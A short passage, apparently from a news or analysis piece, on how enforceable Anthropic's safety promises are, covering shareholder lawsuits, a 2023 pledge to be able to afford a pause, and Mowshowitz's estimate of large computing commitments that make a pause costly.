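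American law already lets Anthropic's shareholders sue over materially misleading statements in a share filing. But they can recover only their own losses, so they have little reason to sue over a broken safety promise that raised the share price. Anthropic also promised little in its filing that they could enforce. According to Mowshowitz, the company made clear there that it would admit the evaluators but would not slow development alone.

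In 2023 Anthropic promised to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause, but some of its largest contracts make a pause more expensive. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times the money it has on hand. A developer that wanted to make such a promise credible could negotiate the right to delay or resell some of the computing power it had agreed to buy if one of its models reached a safety threshold.
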